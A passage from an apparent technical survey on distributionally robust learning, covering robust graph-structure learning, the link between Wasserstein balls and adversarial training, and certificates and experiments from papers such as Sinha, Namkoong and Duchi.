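The causal sets of the previous section require a graph, and often the only evidence about the graph is the same small or noisy sample that led the designer to use a robust method. Twenty variables have 190 possible edges. If none of them exists and the designer tests each one at the usual 5% level, nine or ten false edges will turn up on average. The tests can also miss true edges. With 100 examples, such a test detects a correlation of 0.1 only about 17% of the time. Missing a true edge is usually more harmful than adding a false one, because it can exclude the true distribution from the set.

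One response is to make the search for the graph itself robust.

### One regression for each variable

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Structure Learning for Discrete Pairwise Markov Networks*, look for undirected graphs. In a pairwise Markov network over $n$ variables, each with $k$ possible values, a combination $z$ has probability

$$P(z) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} W^{ij}(z_i, z_j) + \sum_i \theta_i(z_i)\Big).$$

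Variables $i$ and $j$ share an edge if the table $W^{ij}$ has any non-zero entry. Computing $P(z)$ itself would require a sum over all $k^n$ combinations. But if a variable takes one of two given values, the probability of each, given all the other variables, is a logistic function. The search for edges therefore becomes a series of classification problems:

1. Pick a variable and two of its values, and keep the examples in which it takes either of them.
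2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two it is from all the other variables.
3. Average the coefficients over the pairs of values to estimate each table $W^{ij}$.
4. Draw an edge wherever the largest entry of the table is at least $\eta/2$, where $\eta$ is the smallest weight that a true edge may have.

For yes-or-no variables this takes one regression per variable, and for variables with four values it takes six.

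Li and colleagues make the regression in step 2 robust, with either a Wasserstein ball or a KL set. In the Wasserstein version, changing the value of one input variable adds 2 to the transport distance, and swapping the label adds $\kappa$. The dual requires finding the most damaging change to each example. With 12 variables of four values each, this means considering about 8.4 million combinations of inputs and label.

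A greedy search avoids this. For a given number of changes, the total penalty is fixed, and the loss is highest when the adversary changes the variables that shift the score most towards the wrong answer. Suppose an example has a margin of 1, the four largest possible shifts towards the wrong answer are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the penalty is 0.3 per change. The loss minus the total penalty is 0.31 with no changes, 0.39 with one, 0.44 with two and 0.27 with three, so the adversary changes two variables. Sorting the shifts leaves only 24 candidates to check instead of 8.4 million. The KL version is simpler still, because its dual is a smooth function that can be minimised directly.

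### How much data does the graph need?

Let $B$ be the largest total weight attached to any one variable, and let the Wasserstein radius be $c/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ examples. Li and colleagues prove that the method recovers the whole graph with probability $1 - \delta$ once the number of examples is of order

$$\frac{B^2 k^4 e^{14B}}{\eta^4}\left(c^2 + \log\frac{nk}{\delta}\right).$$

The KL version replaces $c^2$ with $c$ and uses a radius of $c/m$. Setting $c = 0$ gives the best earlier bound for non-robust regression, so robustness adds only one term. The number of variables has little effect, since going from 12 to 1,200 raises the logarithm only from 6.9 to 11.5 (for $k = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$). Weak edges greatly increase the amount of data needed, because halving $\eta$ requires 16 times as much.

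The bound describes how the number of examples required grows, but it is useless for planning a study. For a grid of nine variables with four values and edge weights of 0.2, it gives about 50 billion examples before constant factors, while the experiments used at most 10,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound also assumes clean data, and that a guarantee under corruption would need a specific model of the corruption.

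They compared the method with sparse logistic regression on simulated data, where they knew the true graph, and counted a run as a success only if every edge was right. On clean data from six variables with six values each, the Wasserstein version succeeded in about 90% of runs with 3,000 examples. Sparse logistic regression did not reach that rate even with more examples.

They then corrupted the nine-variable grid in two ways. When they replaced half of the examples with random ones, the robust approach still recovered the exact graph about half the time. It hardly ever did when they replaced each individual value with probability 0.3, which leaves only 4% of the examples fully intact ($0.7^9$). At a rate of 0.1, the KL version did worse than the baseline, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to put more weight on pathological examples.

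The comparison somewhat favours the robust versions, because Li and colleagues tuned them on random graphs of the same size but ran the baseline with its developers' suggested settings. Some of the lead, especially on clean data, may therefore come from tuning.

### Edges without arrowheads

Observational data cannot always determine the direction of the arrows in a Bayesian network. In *Distributionally Robust Skeleton Learning of Discrete Bayesian Networks*, Li and Ziebart (2023) therefore estimate the *skeleton*, the graph without its arrowheads. If the designer knows the order of the variables, for instance from their timing, the skeleton and the order determine the direction of every arrow.

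The method encodes each variable as a short vector. For example, the four values of a variable might become (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,0). It then predicts each variable's vector from all the others by linear regression, minimising the worst-case squared error over a Wasserstein ball or a KL set. If a predictor variable's coefficients are all zero, the method draws no edge between it and the predicted variable. The true relations need not be linear, because the method uses the regression only to find neighbours.

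Many older methods search for edges with independence tests and assume *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph. This assumption fails when two influences cancel. Let $X_2 = X_1 + U$ and $X_3 = X_2 - X_1 + V$, where $X_1$, $U$ and $V$ are independent. Then $X_3 = U + V$ is independent of $X_1$, so a test on that pair misses the arrow between them. A regression of $X_3$ on $X_1$ and $X_2$ finds it, with coefficients of −1 and 1. Li and Ziebart do not assume faithfulness.

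However, regression can suggest edges that do not exist. If $X_3$ is the sum of two independent causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and some noise, each with variance 1, the best prediction of $X_1$ from the other two is $(X_3 - X_2)/2$. $X_2$ has a nonzero coefficient even though there is no edge between it and $X_1$. The regression approach works only if variables other than the neighbours have little influence on the prediction and the neighbours are not too strongly related to each other. Li and Ziebart also assume bounded regression errors. Under their conditions, the required sample size grows only logarithmically for graphs in which each variable has a limited number of neighbours. They report better results than existing methods on simulated and real data with several kinds of corruption.

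### Graphs from signals

In some applications the data are measurements at fixed places, such as temperatures in a set of cities, and the graph should connect places that behave alike. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Graph Learning Under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, choose non-negative edge weights $w_{ij}$ that make the *smoothness* penalty small:

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

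If three cities have temperatures of 10, 11 and 20 degrees, an edge of weight 1 adds 1 to the penalty if it joins the first two cities and 100 if it joins the first and third. The total weight is fixed, since otherwise the best graph would have no edges, and a further penalty discourages very large weights.

With a Wasserstein ball around the observed signals, the worst case equals the average smoothness penalty plus the radius times a norm of the graph's weights. A second version restricts the ball to normal distributions. In the first version, the norm term dominates when the radius is very large, and the best graph then gives every possible edge equal weight regardless of the data. This helps explain why the accuracy of the learned graphs first rose with the radius and then fell.

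Zhang and colleagues simulated signals on a graph of 45 nodes in three clusters, added noise, learned the graph, and ran a standard algorithm to find the clusters. The table shows how well the clusters matched those found in the true graph, where 1 is a perfect match. The baseline is the same method without the ball.

| Number of signals | No ball | Any distribution | Normal distributions only |
|---|---|---|---|
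| 80 | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.737 |
| 100 | 0.699 | 0.756 | 0.773 |
| 200 | 0.774 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 1,000 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.799 |

The gain is largest for small samples, as expected from protection against sampling error. But both robust versions scored lower with 1,000 signals than with 200, so random variation seems to be about as large as some of the gains. Zhang and colleagues also chose the radius that gave the best agreement with the true graph, which is impossible when the graph is unknown. They had no true graph for temperatures in 31 Chinese cities, so they could only observe that the learned edges mostly joined cities at similar latitudes.

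### When the data come from several sources

A hospital with few brain scans of its own may have access to thousands from elsewhere, made with other scanners. Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue against simply pooling the scans in *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning*. Suppose two brain regions are independent with variance 1 in each of two equally large sources, but the second scanner adds 4 to both readings. In the pooled data, each region has variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. This suggests an edge between the regions that neither source supports.

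They centre the uncertainty set on a *Wasserstein barycentre* instead, an idea they credit to Lau and Liu. The barycentre is the distribution $Q$ with the smallest weighted sum of squared transport distances to the sources. In the example, it is a normal distribution halfway between the two sources, with variance 1 and no correlation. A Wasserstein ball around it allows for sampling error and for remaining differences between the sources.

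Peng and colleagues' theorem on pooling covers this kind of case, where normal sources share a covariance but differ in their means. Here, subtracting each source's mean before pooling would remove the false correlation as well as the barycentre does. The barycentre offers more than this centring when the covariances differ. For two sources with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the pooled variance is 5 and the barycentre's is 4. Which variance is closer to the truth depends on the target hospital.

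Peng and colleagues also convert the radius for signals into one for products of signal values, because the smoothness penalty depends on those products and the norm formula of Zhang and colleagues comes from a ball around them. Moving a value from 10 to 10.1 changes its square by 2.01, so a radius of 0.1 for signals is far too small for products. Peng and colleagues multiply the signal radius by $2R$, where $R$ is the greatest length a signal can have, and obtain an upper bound on the worst case.

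They set the radius, the sparsity penalty, the source weights and a solver parameter together by treating each iteration of the solver as a layer of a neural network and training the network on signals with known graphs. They report that the method beat seven baselines on simulated data and on ABIDE I, a collection of brain scans from many sites, with the largest gains where target data were scarcest.

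### Learning which features are cheap to change

Differences between sources can also reveal which features to distrust. *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (2021) starts from the complaint that an ordinary Wasserstein ball treats all features alike, and so becomes too large to be useful. Its method, Stable Adversarial Learning, gives each feature $j$ a factor $a_j \ge 1$ and charges the adversary

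$$c(x, x') = \sum_j a_j^2\,(x_j - x_j')^2.$$

The algorithm trains a robust model using the current penalties for perturbing each feature, then measures the model's loss on each source. It adjusts the penalties to reduce the average loss plus a multiple of the largest difference in loss between any two sources, and repeats. Features whose relation to the label differs between sources should end up with low penalties, and stable features with high ones.

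Suppose a human outline predicts pedestrians equally well in two cities, but a zebra crossing predicts them well in only one. For linear logistic regression and a ball of order 1, the square root of this cost gives a penalty of $\rho\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2/a_j^2}$ on the model's weights $w_j$. If the factor $a_j$ is 10 for the outline and 1 for the crossing, and both weights are 3, the penalty is $3.01\rho$. Dropping the crossing reduces it to $0.3\rho$, so the penalty strongly favours relying on the outline. Learning the factors here amounts to learning a separate regularisation strength for each feature.

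The penalties for perturbing each feature can reflect only the differences among the sources. If both cities supplied only daytime photographs, a feature that fails at night looks stable and gets a high penalty, so training does not protect the detector against that failure.

### Does the guarantee survive?

Suppose a designer learns a graph and then uses the same data to build an uncertainty set from it. If the graph is right with probability at least $1-\delta$, and a set built from the right graph contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$, then the set built from the learned graph contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta-\beta$. For example, if both probabilities are at least 95%, the guarantee is at least 90%. Using the data twice doesn't weaken this bound, because whenever the learned graph is right, the set is the same one the designer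 would have built knowing the graph in advance.

The difficulty is knowing $\delta$. With 100 examples, a test misses the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier example 83% of the time. A set that then treats the two variables as independent excludes the true distribution at every radius, so it contains the truth at most 17% of the time, even if the designer believes the figure is 95%. Using half the data to learn the graph and the other half to build the set leaves fewer examples for finding the edge, so the test misses it more often. Missing a dependence this weak may do little harm to predictions, but the formal guarantee no longer holds. For corrupted data, the recovery theorem of Li and colleagues gives no value of $\delta$.

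A designer can reduce the risk by keeping doubtful edges, since a G-causal ball only requires the learned graph to include every true arrow. In the Markov network method, lowering the threshold from $\eta/2$ to $\eta/4$ keeps all the true edges even if the estimated weights are off by up to $3\eta/4$ instead of $\eta/2$. By the same theorem, allowing this larger error reduces the number of examples needed to about a fifth, but the lower threshold also keeps more false edges. For a causal set, the designer must still orient the edges, and a larger sample does not help where observational data cannot determine the direction.

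Errors in the learned graph do less harm with moment sets, because the graph only determines which averages the adversary must match, and matching the average for a pair of labels is valid whether or not a true edge joins them. But the designer has to allow for choosing the pairs after seeing the data. Suppose the algorithm selects 19 pairs from 20 labels and measures one feature for each pair. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the tolerance formula for minimax risk classifiers gives 0.115 for 19 pairs fixed in advance and 0.134 for all 190 possible pairs. With the larger tolerance, the guarantee holds whichever pairs the algorithm selects.

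## When is standard adversarial training a special case?

Someone who can compute how a neural network's loss depends on each pixel can often flip its answer with changes too small for people to see. *Standard adversarial training* is the usual defence. It trains the model on the worst perturbation of each input within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(\theta, (x_i', y_i)\big).$$

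The label $y_i$ stays the same because the change is assumed to be too small to alter what the image shows. Standard adversarial training is a DRO problem whose uncertainty set is a particular Wasserstein ball, even though its formula contains no set of distributions and each maximum involves only one example.

### Searching for the worst input

For a neural network the inner maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly. Training therefore approximates it by *projected gradient ascent*:

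1. Start at a random point within distance $\varepsilon$ of the training input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and take a small step that raises the loss.
3. If the step leaves the permitted region, return to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then use the resulting input to update the model.

If the distance is the largest change in any pixel, step 2 changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Step 3 then clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and sets $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation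 because it takes a single step.

With a linear model, adversarial training doesn't have to search for the worst perturbation. Moving the input by $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the worst logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m + \varepsilon\|w\|_*})$, where $m$ is the original margin.

### Why this is a Wasserstein ball

Wasserstein distances of order 1 and 2 depend on how far a transport plan moves probability on average. The distance of *infinite order*, $W_\infty$, is the length of the longest move in a plan that makes this length as small as possible. If labels are fixed, the ball $W_\infty(\hat P_n, Q) \le \varepsilon$ therefore lets the adversary move every training point by up to $\varepsilon$.

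For any model $\theta$, the worst-case risk over this ball equals the objective of adversarial training. The proof has two halves.

- **The worst perturbations form a distribution in the ball.** Let $x_i^*$ be the worst input within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$, and let $Q^*$ put probability $1/n$ on each pair $(x_i^*, y_i)$. Sending every example to its perturbed version moves nothing further than $\varepsilon$, so $Q^*$ is in the ball. Its expected loss is the adversarial training objective, so the worst-case risk is at least that large.
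- **No distribution in the ball does more damage.** Take any $Q$ in the ball and a plan that moves no probability further than $\varepsilon$. All the probability that starts at example $i$ ends at inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$ and keeps the label $y_i$. The loss there is at most $\ell(\theta, (x_i^*, y_i))$. Averaging over the examples shows that the expected loss under $Q$ is at most the adversarial training objective.

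The two objectives are equal for every model, so they have the same minimisers. Staib and Jegelka (2017) state this equality in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*.

The proof needs few conditions. A worst input exists if the loss is continuous in the input and the permitted region is closed and bounded. Without these conditions, the proof uses suprema instead of maxima and replaces $x_i^*$ with inputs whose loss is arbitrarily close to the supremum. If a continuous distribution replaces the sample, the expectations must exist and there must be a measurable way to choose the worst inputs. The loss need not be convex, so the result covers neural networks. However, the result concerns the exact maximum. Gradient ascent may stop at a weaker perturbation, and the training loss then understates the worst-case risk.

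Adversarial training and distributionally robust learning must also use the same loss, and training rarely uses the error rate as its loss. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss always ranks models by their worst-case error rate only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label. This holds for every Wasserstein order, including infinity, and it excludes cross-entropy.

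The rankings can differ badly. Suppose one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 50.1% on every image, and another gives it 49.9% on 99% of the images and nearly 100% on the rest. If no permitted perturbation changes these outputs, the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.691 for the first classifier and 0.688 for the second. The second therefore scores better under adversarial training with cross-entropy, even though it is wrong on 99% of the images and the first is always right. These classifiers are contrived, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two criteria appear to rank in opposite orders.

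### A limit per point or a limit on average

A ball of finite order $p$ limits only an average, $(\mathbb{E}[d^p])^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$, where $d$ is the distance a point moves. If no point moves further than $\varepsilon$, this average cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, so the finite-order adversary can make every attack that the per-input adversary can. The worst-case risk under the finite-order adversary is therefore at least as high at the same radius.

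Suppose a classifier correctly classifies four equally weighted training points, which lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 from its decision boundary, and that a point on the boundary counts as an error. If each point can move by at most 0.2, only the nearest one can reach the boundary, so the worst-case error rate is 25%.

If the limit of 0.2 applies to the average distance instead, the adversary faces a *fractional knapsack problem*, as Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) show in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. It should move the nearest points first, and may move part of a point's probability.

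| Distance to the boundary | Probability moved | Budget used | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

The budget runs out when four fifths of the third point's probability has reached the boundary, which gives an error rate of 70%. Wasserstein duality gives the same figure. If the adversary had to move whole points, it could move only two, for an error rate of 50%. Splitting makes this much difference because there are only four points. An optimal attack never needs to split more than one point, so with 10,000 points splitting adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

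Raising the order penalizes long moves more heavily and brings the result closer to that of the per-input adversary. At a radius of 0.2, the worst-case error rates are as follows.

| Order of the ball | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 70% | 56% | 44% | 27% | 25% |

The difference is also large for real networks. Le and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that is 84.6% accurate on the original test images. With a radius of 8/255, their strongest attacks lowered its accuracy to 55.5% at infinite order, 25.2% at order 2 and 12.9% at order 1.

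For smooth losses and small radii, a formula in Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, explains the extra damage. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at input $i$. The loss increases by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the mean of the $g_i$ at infinite order, and $\varepsilon$ times their root mean square at order 2. If $g_i$ is 0.1 for three inputs and 0.9 for a fourth, the mean is 0.30 and the root mean square is 0.46. The per-input adversary moves all four inputs equally far, while the order-2 adversary moves the fourth nine times as far as the others. If all the $g_i$ are equal, both adversaries increase the loss by approximately the same amount.

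A shared budget complicates training, because how far one image may move depends on how far the others move. The training algorithm in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has to estimate each batch's share of the budget. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) replaces the budget with a penalty on movement, which the next section covers.

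Staib and Jegelka suggest that training against the stronger adversary may make a model robust on new data. By the triangle inequality, if the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training sample, the worst-case risk at radius $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ is an upper bound on the true risk under per-input perturbations of size $\varepsilon_2$. For images, however, $\varepsilon_1$ shrinks so slowly as the sample grows that the bound has little practical use.

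### Which classifier does each adversary favour?

Suppose one classifier separates the four points with every point 0.25 from its boundary, and another separates them with every point 0.9 away. If the adversary can move each point by at most 0.2, both classifiers have a worst-case error of zero, so the criterion does not distinguish between them. If the limit of 0.2 applies to the average movement instead, their worst-case errors are $0.2/0.25 = 80\%$ and $0.2/0.9 \approx 22\%$, so the criterion selects the classifier with the wider margin.

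Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove this in general for order 1 and a small enough radius. Among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, the DRO solution is the one that maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. The restriction on the radius is severe, though. If the classes are separable and the examples have equal weight, the radius must be below the largest possible margin divided by $n$. With 10,000 examples and a largest possible margin of 0.9, the radius must be below 0.00009.

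At larger radii the DRO solution maximises a CVaR of the distances: the average distance to the boundary among the nearest fraction $\rho$ of the data, where $\rho$ is the lowest achievable worst-case error. It may then sacrifice a few points to move the boundary away from many others. For linear classifiers with fixed labels, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the problem amounts to minimising

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_* + \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; 1 - \max\{0,\; y(w \cdot x + b)\}\}\right].$$

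The second term is the *ramp loss*, a hinge loss capped at 1. A badly mislabelled point therefore adds at most 1/N to the objective, where N is the number of data points, whereas the ordinary hinge loss can grow without limit. The cap makes the problem non-convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in the paper's simulations.

### Methods that compare two predictions

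Several popular variants of adversarial training do not fit the basic formula, because their loss depends on both the original input $x$ and the perturbed input $x'$. Let $h(x)$ be the model's label probabilities for $x$, and $h_y(x)$ the probability of the correct label. Bui and colleagues consider three methods, each of which adds a loss on the original input to $\beta$ times the largest value of an adversarial term:

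| Method | Adversarial term | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | $-\log h_y(x')$ | 0.51 |
| TRADES | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h(x') \,\|\, h(x))$ | 0.31 |
| MART | $(1 - h_y(x))\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h(x') \,\|\, h(x))$ | 0.03 |

In the example, a two-label detector gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the perturbed one. TRADES penalises the change in the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. MART also penalises this change, but less when the model was confident and correct on the original image.

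To bring these methods into DRO, Bui and colleagues write each example as a triple $(x, x, y)$. The adversary may move one copy of the input, but moving the other copy or changing the label has infinite cost. The loss can then compare the two copies.

If moves longer than $\varepsilon$ have infinite cost, every remaining move costs at most $\varepsilon$. An average budget of $\varepsilon$ then never binds, and the adversary can perturb each input separately. Adversarial training is therefore also a special case of DRO with a budget on the *average* cost, provided the cost has this cutoff. The proof uses the dual formula. For any multiplier $\lambda > 0$, the dual is at least the adversarial training objective, because $\lambda\varepsilon$ is at least the penalty for any permitted move. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the dual approaches that objective.

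Bui and colleagues assume that the loss is bounded above and the cost is lower semicontinuous, and their proof also uses continuity of the loss on the permitted region. Cross-entropy is bounded only if the model's probabilities stay above some fixed positive number. The theorem covers a version of MART that searches for the input with the highest value of the training objective, whereas the original MART searches for the input with the highest cross-entropy.

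The theorem shows that the framework includes these methods as special cases. It gives no reason to expect that relaxing the cutoff will make a model more robust, which has to be tested experimentally.

### What each adversary may change

The table compares the main adversaries. The comparison assumes fixed training inputs for the moment set and an infinite cost of changing labels for the Wasserstein ball.

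| Adversary | Inputs | Labels given inputs | Example weights | Group shares | Must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-divergence set | No | Only the mix of labels already seen with an input | Yes | Yes | Divergence within the radius |
| Mix of known groups | No | Only through the mix of groups | Only for whole groups | Yes, freely | Distribution within each group |
| Moment set | No | Yes | No | Only for groups that depend on the label | Chosen feature averages |
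| Wasserstein ball of finite order | Yes, within an average limit | Only by moving inputs | No, but it may split an example | Yes, by moving inputs between groups | Average cost within the radius |
| Standard adversarial training | Yes, each by up to $\varepsilon$ | Only by moving inputs | No | Only if groups lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other | Each example's label and weight |

Adversarial training that perturbs each input separately does not protect against a change in the population, because every example keeps its weight. If small perturbations cause no additional mistakes, it selects detector A over detector B, as ERM does, even though A makes twice as many errors as B at night.

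Increasing $\varepsilon$ is a poor remedy. Suppose the darkening described earlier, a Euclidean distance of 30, turns a day photograph into a night one. At order 1, raising the night share from 10% to 50% requires a radius of $0.4 \times 30 = 12$, and raising it to 10.1% requires only 0.03. At infinite order, both changes require a radius of 30, because even one converted photograph has to move that far. With that radius, the adversary can darken every photograph and even erase the pedestrian from some.

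Reweighting fails on perturbed inputs for the opposite reason. It can change how much an example counts, but not the example itself. In the four-point example, the classifier classifies all the training data correctly, so its error rate is zero under every reweighting and every mix of groups, at any radius. But moving one point by 0.1 causes an error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright likewise see no strong theoretical link between f-divergence sets and adversarial training.

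A designer who expects both perturbed inputs and shifts in group proportions can combine the two adversaries. In group DRO, for instance, the designer can replace each example's loss with its highest loss under any perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary then perturbs every input and puts all the weight on the group with the highest resulting loss.

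## How do the two compare in accuracy, guarantees and cost?

Training against a Wasserstein ball of finite order is difficult because all the examples share one budget for movement. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi avoid this problem in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* by fixing the penalty on movement instead of the budget.

### Training with a fixed price

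With labels fixed and the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_\gamma(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sup_{x'}\left\{\ell\big(\theta, (x', y_i)\big) - \gamma\,\|x' - x_i\|^2\right\}.$$

This is the expectation in the Wasserstein dual, but the designer chooses $\gamma$ instead of minimising over it. Training repeats three steps:

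1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from the original input, use gradient ascent to raise the loss minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved.
3. Update the model with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input.

The penalty method has no limit to enforce, so step 2 needs no projection. Each example moves until moving further would add more to the penalty than to the loss. The designer learns the radius only afterwards, by averaging the squared distances that the examples moved. A designer who needs a particular radius has to search for the matching penalty weight, and Bai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a given weight may be far from optimal for that radius.

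### When gradient ascent finds the worst case

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most $L$ in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by $2\gamma$. If $\gamma > L/2$, the difference is strongly concave: it has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. (Sinha and colleagues state the stricter condition $\gamma > L$, which also covers other costs.)

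In the earlier one-dimensional logistic model with weight 2, half the examples are at 1 with label +1 and half are at −1 with label −1. Here $L = 1$, so any penalty above 0.5 is enough. With a penalty of 1, every example moves 0.156 towards the boundary, which raises the average loss from 0.127 to 0.170.

With a penalty weight of 0.4, the search can miss the worst case. For a positive example at 1.2, gradient ascent with small steps stops after moving about 0.48, where the loss minus the penalty is 0.12. A second peak near −1, on the wrong side of the boundary, has a value of 0.19, so the search underestimates the worst-case value by more than a third.

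Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the loss can have upward kinks that no finite penalty on perturbations can smooth out. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. They therefore recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). The method still runs on a ReLU network, but without the guarantee.

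For smooth losses and a large enough penalty, the average squared gradient of the robust objective shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, apart from a fixed error caused by inexact inner searches. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same rate on smooth non-convex problems. The result guarantees a point where the robust objective is nearly flat, which may not be the best model.

### What the certificate covers

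Every price gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and the inner search has already computed most of it. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, for every model and every budget $\rho$ on the average squared distance,

$$\text{worst-case risk} \le \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_\gamma(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \epsilon_n(t).$$

The left side is the worst case over a ball around the *true* training distribution, and $\epsilon_n(t)$ accounts for sampling error. Apart from that term, the bound is exact at the budget that the perturbed examples used and looser at other budgets. The table shows this for the one-dimensional example with a penalty of 1, treating the two clusters as the whole distribution.

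| Budget (average squared distance) | Certificate | Actual worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| 0.024 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.09 | 0.235 | 0.220 |
| 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.313 |

The certificate also covers per-input perturbations of the same size, because the ball contains all of them. Standard adversarial training provides no comparable guarantee, because its training loss can understate the worst case. Separate verification methods can give upper bounds on the worst case when each input's perturbation is limited, but Sinha and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-hard and that faster approximations may not scale to large networks.

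The certificate has several limits:

- **It bounds the loss, not the error rate.** A misclassified example has a log loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.170 implies an error rate of at most 24%. In the example, the adversary can actually cause errors on only 2.4% of the data with that budget.
- **The sampling term can be enormous for a deep network.** Sinha and colleagues leave it out of their plots and say that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. A version for one particular labelled test set needs no such term, but it says nothing about other inputs.
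- **The inner search must find the true peak.** On the MNIST digits, the problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at the main price. When they halved the price, it was no longer concave for more than 10% of the images.
- **The distance must be suitable.** Subtracting a multiple of the squared *largest* pixel change does not add downward curvature in every direction, so the guarantee does not extend to the distance that most work on image attacks uses.

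The method gives a useful guarantee for smooth models when the perturbations are small, but when they are large it is a heuristic, like competing methods.

### Early experiments on digits and a balancing task

Sinha and colleagues compared five methods on MNIST: ERM, their method, and three forms of per-input adversarial training. To make the perturbation budgets comparable, they set the per-input limit to the root-mean-square distance that their method moved the examples. All the iterative methods used 15 steps. Every method was at least 99% accurate on unmodified test images. Under small perturbations, all the adversarial methods made fewer errors than ERM, and Sinha and colleagues' method made the fewest. Its advantage shrank with larger budgets, and it did worse under large attacks than models trained to withstand a limit on each pixel.

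In 2018, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training. The inner search takes up most of that time in both approaches, so using a penalty instead of a per-input limit hardly affected training time.

The matched budgets and step counts make this a fair comparison for its time, but 15 steps of gradient ascent is a weak test by later standards. The experiment also does not show whether the adversary was necessary. The fixed-penalty model had much smaller loss gradients near the test images, and it is possible to shrink those gradients by penalising them directly, but none of the five methods did.

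Sinha and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to testing a change in conditions. Agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The robust agent trained with each next state shifted towards a worse one, subject to a penalty for the shift. They then changed the physics and measured how many steps each agent kept the pole up, to a maximum of 400.

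| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These gains are large, and the agents did equally well in the original environment. The robust agent also learned faster there, which Sinha and colleagues suggest may be because the perturbations made it explore more. Better exploration could also explain part of the gain in the harder environments. Sinha and colleagues did not compare the robust agent with a per-input adversary, because a matching limit was hard to define for this task.

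### Attacks with a shared budget

Researchers who used a Wasserstein ball to motivate their training methods still tested the trained models with per-input attacks. In 2023, Bai and colleagues introduced an attack that uses the shared budget directly. It relies on sensitivity analysis, which they also used to derive the small-radius formula in the previous section.

Suppose the limit on each image applies to its largest pixel change. Let $g_i$ be the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient over the pixels of image $i$, and let $\Upsilon$ be the root mean square of the $g_i$. For a ball of order 2, one attack step is

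$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha\,\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell_i),$$

followed by a projection that keeps the whole data set within the budget. Without the factor $g_i/\Upsilon$, this is the step of a standard per-input attack. In the earlier example with gradients of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the factors are 0.22 for the first three images and 1.96 for the fourth.

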